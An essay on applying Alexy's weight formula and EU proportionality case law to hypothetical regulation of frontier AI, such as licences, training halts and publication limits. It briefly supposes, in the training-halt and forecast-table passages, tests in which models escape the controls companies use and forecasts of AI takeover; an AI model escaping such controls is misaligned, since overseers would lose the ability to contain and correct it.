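**Result = (intensity × abstract weight × reliability, for the right) ÷ (intensity × abstract weight × reliability, for the aim)**

If the burden on the right divided by the benefit to the aim is above 1, the right prevails and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, the aim prevails, and if it is exactly 1, the legislature may choose. *Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* explains that a measure is disproportionate only if the burden outweighs the benefit, so a measure is still proportionate when the two are equal.

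No court uses such numbers, which Alexy offers only as an illustration, but courts do grade burdens in words. In one of his examples, the German satirical magazine *Titanic* had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court awarded him 12,000 marks, which the Federal Constitutional Court considered a serious interference with freedom of expression. The first insult belonged to a series of jokes about people's surnames at birth and did the officer moderate harm at most, so it could not justify damages. The second humiliated him, and the court accepted damages for it because that harm was serious too. In Alexy's numbers, dividing the interference with expression by the harm to the officer gives at least 4 ÷ 2 = 2 for the first insult and 4 ÷ 4 = 1 for the second.

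### A deployment licence and a halt to training

Suppose a company challenges a deployment licence by invoking its freedom to conduct a business. The intensity is 2, because the company may not sell its model yet but can keep it, use it in-house and apply again. The abstract weight is 1, because Article 16 of the Charter protects that freedom only in qualified terms. The reliability is 1, because nobody doubts that the licence burdens the company.

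On the other side, an AI-assisted attack could kill many people, and the right to life has the highest abstract weight, so both factors score 4. Suppose the evidence is as weak as the formula allows and scores 1/4. The calculation is then:

(2 × 1 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5

The licence stands, and better evidence would only strengthen the government's case.

Now suppose a law halts all training of frontier models and a university relies on freedom of research. The intensity rises to 4, because the scientists cannot continue this line of work at all. Article 13 has stronger wording than Article 16, so the abstract weight is 2. With the same aim and the same weak evidence, the result changes:

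(4 × 2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4 × 1/4) = 8 ÷ 4 = 2

The university wins. If the government improves its evidence from "not evidently false" to "plausible", the aim's side doubles to 8 and the result falls to 1, which leaves the decision to the legislature. The government therefore does not need to prove that a catastrophe is coming. Forecasts of an AI takeover might score only 1/4, but tests in which models repeatedly escaped the controls that companies use could raise the score to 1/2.

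The second result depends heavily on research having twice the abstract weight of business. If both scored 1, the result for the halt would be 4 ÷ 4 = 1 even on the weakest evidence, and the halt would stand. Neither the Charter nor the ECHR supplies these scores. In *Abstract Weight Revisited*, García-Yzaguirre defends abstract weight as a priority between principles that is separate from the facts of the case and can be overridden by other considerations. A judge would still have to explain where that priority came from, and the wording of the two articles only partly explains it.

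Business freedom, with an abstract weight of 1, cannot outweigh an aim that scores 4 on both intensity and abstract weight, because even a total ban gives no more than 1. Similarly, the companies in the tobacco cases lost even when the EU had banned a whole product.

A later version of the formula makes it slightly easier for companies to win. *Principios formales* (Alexy, 2014) divides reliability into the quality of the factual evidence and the certainty of the value judgments, and multiplies the two, so reliability can fall to 1/16. With 1/16 in the first calculation, the aim's side falls to 1 and the company wins by 2 to 1. A government might face this result if it relied mainly on the interests of people who will be born centuries from now, because lawyers disagree about how much those interests count. It would therefore have a stronger case if it relied on the interests of people who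 are already alive.

### When experts disagree

When Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the country's ban on cannabis, the legislature thought the drug very dangerous and opponents of the ban thought the danger slight. The court found that science had not settled the matter, and it upheld the ban.

Alexy reconstructs the decision by scoring the interference with liberty as moderate (2) and the evidence for each view of the danger as plausible (1/2). If the danger is great (4), the result is 2 ÷ (4 × 1/2) = 1 and the ban stands. If the danger is slight (1), the result is 2 ÷ (1 × 1/2) = 4 and the ban falls. Because the two views are equally well supported, the legislature may decide which to act on. Matthias Klatt and Johannes Schmidt, two other German legal theorists, object that this gives the legislature too much freedom.

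Their objection matters for AI because a parliament could choose the most alarming of several plausible forecasts and thereby decide whether its own law was proportionate. Alexy answers that a legislature that could act only on certain facts would be nearly paralysed in areas such as commerce, security and the environment. But he holds that a democratic mandate, while it allows parliament to use uncertain evidence, adds no weight to the aim. Otherwise, a serious interference with a right for the sake of a moderately important aim would become lawful just because parliament had voted for it.

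The manifestly inappropriate standard can give the legislature more leeway than this, because an EU court applying it does not reassess the weight of each side.

### What the restriction adds to safety

Alexy rates the aim by what would happen if the state did not adopt the measure. In the *Titanic* case, that meant the harm to the officer if he received no damages. For an AI licence, it means what would happen without the licence but with the AI Act, criminal law, network security and whatever models people can get from abroad. The easiest mistake with the formula is to skip this comparison and give the aim an intensity of 4 because a catastrophe would be terrible.

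If the licence adds only a little to those protections, the aim's intensity is 1, and the first calculation becomes 2 ÷ (1 × 4 × 1/4) = 2. The company then wins, even though the catastrophe is as large as before. If the licence adds a moderate amount, the result is 1. The original result of 0.5 depends on the licence closing a serious gap.

Two models with identical abilities can therefore receive different scores. A licence adds more when a company wants to publish the weights than when it hosts the model itself, and it adds little in either case if someone has already published a comparable model.

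The evidence must also address whether the measure would work. A government may have strong evidence that a model can break into computer networks but weak evidence that a licence would keep attackers from using such models. The reliability score should reflect the weaker evidence.

The formula has no separate factor for probability. Reliability is not a substitute, because a government can have very good evidence that a risk is small. Probability fits most naturally into the aim's intensity. Suppose an attack that would kill ten million people has a one in a thousand chance of happening in the next decade, and a licence would cut that chance by a tenth. A licence that left the probability unchanged would save nobody, but this one would save 1,000 lives on average, which most judges would surely call serious.

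### Can judges weigh such different things?

Some legal theorists doubt that anyone can rationally compare a scientist's freedom with other people's lives. Stavros Tsakyrakis, a Greek constitutional lawyer, argued in *Proportionality: An assault on human rights?* (2009) that balancing presents moral choices as if they were neutral measurements. The AI illustrations give his argument some support, since choosing 1 for business and 2 for research largely determined the outcome.

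Francisco Urbina's *A Critique of Proportionality and Balancing* (2017) argues that the values at stake are incommensurable, meaning that they share no property by which one can be measured against the other. *Rights in the Balance*, Mathews's (2017) review of the book, illustrates the problem with a government that stops the publication of secret military documents. A court must sacrifice some security or some freedom of expression, and it has no common unit for comparing the two losses.

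Alexy replies that judges compare the two things indirectly, by how important each is from the point of view of the constitution, and that they need only a rough scale to do so. People who disagree about what the constitution requires are still disagreeing about the same question. Urbina answers that "importance for the constitution" is itself made up of incommensurable values, so the new label does not remove the difficulty.

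Urbina's example is a buyer choosing between a small, pretty house and a large, ugly one. Urbina thinks the buyer has a reason to choose either but no conclusive reason. Mathews finds this unrealistic, because a buyer can sensibly prefer a house that is only slightly less attractive and has twice as many bedrooms. On Urbina's logic, nobody could even say which house was prettier if one had the better dining room and the other the better living room.

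Mathews is more persuasive in clear cases. A judge can find that checking whether a paper explains how to make a nerve agent justifies a two-week delay, without believing that delay and safety share a unit. Other scholars defend balancing without relying on a common unit. Chapman (2013) argues in *Incommensurability, Proportionality, and Defeasibility* that judges can compare the proportion to which each value is satisfied, even if the values are incommensurable. In *"Balancing as reasoning" and the problems of legally unaided adjudication*, Möller treats balancing as a moral argument about how much of each value to protect.

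The objection is stronger in close cases. Suppose judges cannot decide whether the benefits of a 24-month pause outweigh the harm to research. If the two sides were exactly equal, shortening the pause to 23 months should settle the matter in the government's favour, yet most judges would probably still be undecided. The philosopher Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par" rather than equal. A result of 1 can therefore give a false impression of precision, though leaving the choice to the legislature may still be sensible.

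Urbina would replace balancing with fixed legal categories and strict priority for rights, which resembles American constitutional law. The state might then never be able to require permission to publish a scientific paper but always be able to require it to release model weights. Researchers would know in advance whether they needed permission. But Mathews points out that because charters state rights so broadly, judges would have to create the categories and their exceptions. Source code is partly an explanation and partly a tool, so judges deciding which category it belonged to would probably weigh the same considerations as they do when balancing.

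### Enormous stakes

Urbina also objects that rights concern what each person is entitled to, and that a court should not trade them for the greatest total benefit. Extinction risk illustrates this concern. If judges multiplied deaths by probability, a one in ten million chance of human extinction would count as 800 deaths, since about eight billion people are alive. A government could then justify closing computer science departments by describing some remote path from a lecture to extinction.

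A three-step scale prevents a speculative disaster from outweighing every right merely because of its size. A restriction's aim can score no more than 4 × 4 = 16, and no more than 4 on the weakest evidence. A serious interference with a right of abstract weight 2 scores 8, so the right prevails over an aim backed only by the weakest evidence, however many people the imagined disaster would kill. Under *Pfizer*, in which an EU court required more than conjecture to ban an antibiotic, the most speculative disasters would not be weighed at all.

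Some rights also cannot be weighed against other interests. In 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane, because the state may not kill innocent passengers to save others. Similarly, no European government could lawfully torture an engineer to find a hidden copy of a dangerous model, even if it believed humanity was at risk.

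People who take extinction seriously have the opposite complaint. An attack that killed 10,000 people and a disaster that killed everyone would both score 4, although the second would kill 800,000 times as many and prevent all future generations. A halt to training also scores 4, so it is rated as serious as human extinction.

Alexy offers a finer scale with nine steps, from 1 for a very trivial interference to 256 for a very serious one. He made each step double the last so that rights would gain strength quickly as interferences became worse. For instance, a life sentence for dropping a cigar stub would give a ratio of 256 to 1. He doubts that a much finer scale would be useful, because nobody could say what "seriously slightly moderate" meant.

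On this scale, a court could give extinction 256 and a halt to training 64, the lowest of the three serious grades. With the other scores unchanged, the university's case becomes:

(64 × 2 × 1) ÷ (256 × 4 × 1/4) = 128 ÷ 256 = 0.5

The university now loses on the same facts and the same weak evidence. The finer scale counts extinction as worse than a halt to research, but it also brings back the first worry, because harm can now vary by a factor of 256 and the quality of the evidence only by a factor of four. A court that used finer grades for harm would need finer grades for evidence too, which Alexy allows. If takeover forecasts scored 1/16 for evidence quality, the university would win again, by 128 to 64.

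European courts would probably keep to coarse grades and leave it to the legislature to distinguish between a terrible disaster and extinction. A state could still act on good evidence. If the government could reliably show that halting training would prevent a catastrophe, the original three-step calculation would give 8 ÷ 16 = 0.5, and courts would uphold the halt.

### Four measures against five rights

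Judges can also balance in general terms, settling a type of conflict once and adjusting the answer when the facts are unusual. Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, propose something similar for assessments under the AI Act. They use proportionality to decide which right has priority in a given scenario, and they allow new facts to overturn that conclusion. They also observe that an assessor must consider many more scenarios for a general-purpose model than for a system with one use.

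The forecasts below take the same approach but are based on decided cases rather than Alexy's numbers. They assume a clearly drafted law, a real right of appeal, and evidence of dangerous abilities from tests of actual models. "Stands" means the right would probably not defeat the measure.

| Measure | Right | Likely result | Confidence | What could change the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment licence | Business | Stands | High | The authority refuses every application or never defines "safe" |
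| Deployment licence | Property | Stands | High | The state cancels an existing licence without reasons or notice |
| Deployment licence | Research | Stands | High | The law also forbids experiments on unreleased models |
| Deployment licence | Expression | Stands | Moderate | The authority objects to a model's opinions |
| Deployment licence | Privacy | Stands | Moderate | Officials gain general access to users' conversations |
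| Training licence | Business | Stands | Moderate | Judges review the law strictly, and supervision after release works equally well |
| Training licence | Property | Stands | High | The state stops a run it had licensed and offers no transition or payment |
| Training licence | Research | Stands | Moderate | The authority judges the research question instead of the safeguards |
| Training licence | Expression | Stands | Moderate | The law sets its threshold by testing political persuasion |
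| Training licence | Privacy | Stands | Moderate | Training spreads to ordinary computers, and the state monitors everyone |
| Capability limit | Business | Stands | Moderate | A permanent limit has no review, and nobody explains why licensing would fail |
| Capability limit | Property | Stands, perhaps with compensation | High | The state destroys weights that it could have stored safely |
| Capability limit | Research | A pause could go either way; a permanent limit based only on forecasts falls | Low | Tests show that models escape the controls companies use |
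| Capability limit | Expression | Stands | Low | Users show after some years what they have lost |
| Capability limit | Privacy | Stands | Moderate | Inspectors may search premises without stating a purpose |
| Publication restriction | Business | Stands | High | The law also stops the company from selling access |
| Publication restriction | Property | Stands | High | The authority gives secret methods to a competitor |
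| Publication restriction | Research | Falls for most papers; stands for dangerous weights | Moderate | A paper contains instructions that readers could follow at home |
| Publication restriction | Expression | Falls for most papers; stands for dangerous weights | Moderate | The same weights are already freely available |
| Publication restriction | Privacy | Stands | Moderate | Officials search researchers' messages for unpublished work |

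A measure has to be justified under every right that an affected person can invoke. A general duty to submit AI papers for approval would probably violate freedom of expression, even though it takes nobody's property and barely affects most companies' sales. If a court struck down that duty, the government could still keep a restriction on model weights, provided the law treated weights separately. If one vague clause covered papers, code and weights together, the government would risk losing the whole clause.

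These forecasts are most certain where the decided cases are most similar to the AI restriction at issue. Amazon failed to show that costly duties on large platforms breached its business freedom, and a Swedish restaurant company failed to show that losing its alcohol licence breached its right to property. The least certain forecast is for a capability limit challenged under freedom of research, because the closest precedent, Germany's gene technology judgment, did not involve a ban.

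The forecasts and the formula give different results for companies. If a deployment licence added little to safety, business freedom would prevail under the formula, but the company could still lose under the lenient review in *Amazon*. *Alexy and the German Model of Proportionality* argues more broadly that Alexy's theory does not represent how courts apply the proportionality test. The formula is more useful to a legislature deciding what evidence to collect than to a company estimating its chances before the EU courts.

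### Do light burdens add up?

Courts usually test one measure against one right, but a developer or researcher would be subject to all the rules at once. The German lawyer Jan Henrik Klement distinguishes between several burdens on one person, one measure that burdens many people, and a single burden that affects several rights.

A refused training licence belongs in the last group. It may restrict the developer's business, property and research rights together, but the developer suffers one loss, so adding the scores for each right would count it three times. Hofmann (2008), in *Grundrechtskonkurrenz oder Schutzbereichsverstärkung?*, notes that many cases before the German constitutional court involve several rights and that separating them is often difficult. The developer can still benefit from invoking more than one right, because judges may review the same refusal more strictly under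 freedom of research than under business freedom.

Separate burdens on the same person can add up, at least in German law. Buchholz (2024), in *Additive Grundrechtseingriffe in der Fallbearbeitung*, quotes the Federal Constitutional Court's view that interferences which are minor on their own may together become serious enough to be unlawful. In its first decision on the "federal emergency brake", a set of Covid restrictions, the court also held that the legislature could not weigh each interference only in isolation.

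Lawyers disagree about when separate burdens on rights should be added together. Buchholz would require that the burdens fall on the same person at the same time, and either pursue the same aim or work in a similar way. Some scholars would add up only interferences with a single right. Buchholz considers this too narrow, because when the police monitor both a person's home and telephone, that person suffers one large loss of privacy, even though two different articles protect them. He would instead ask whether the rights serve the same protective purpose.

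Suppose a university team waits four months for a training licence, another month to register as a customer for computing power, and three more months for permission to publish. Each authority can call its own delay reasonable, but the team has lost eight months, and a foreign group may have published first. There is a good case for adding the training and publication delays together, since freedom of research derives largely from freedom of thought and expression. The registration delay could also count if it held up the research, but registration's intrusion on the scientists' privacy is a different kind of loss. The government might object that the delays came one after another. Buchholz would answer that an earlier burden still counts if its effects continue, and the team is still eight months behind.

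The team's best argument is that the state could achieve the same safety with a lighter combination of rules. One authority could check the team's identity, security and publication plan in a single procedure. If it ran all three checks in parallel and finished within four months, the government would have trouble justifying an eight-month wait.

Alexy's numbers are of little help in adding up burdens. The values 1, 2 and 4 are labels for rough grades rather than measured amounts, so three light burdens do not amount to three-quarters of a serious one. It is also unclear how far the two European courts would follow the German approach. The Strasbourg court already considers cumulative effects when it reviews prison conditions, as in *Dougoz v Greece* (2001), but overcrowded cells are very different from a developer's paperwork.

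If a refused licence slightly inconveniences ten million users, none of them suffers a serious interference. Klement argues that looking only at individual rights cannot capture how such small interferences add up. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court of Justice gave weight to the fact that data retention affected almost everyone in Europe, but that interference was also serious for each person. The users' combined loss would probably count mainly as a public interest that the legislature has to consider alongside the public interest in safety.

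Adding up the burdens does not always favour the person who bears them. Buchholz points out that several measures with the same aim usually work better together, so the benefit weighed against those burdens grows too. But measures can also make each other less necessary. If a training licence already requires a developer to test its model and remove dangerous abilities, a deployment licence adds less than it would alone. A government that wanted both would have to show what each contributes once the other is in force.
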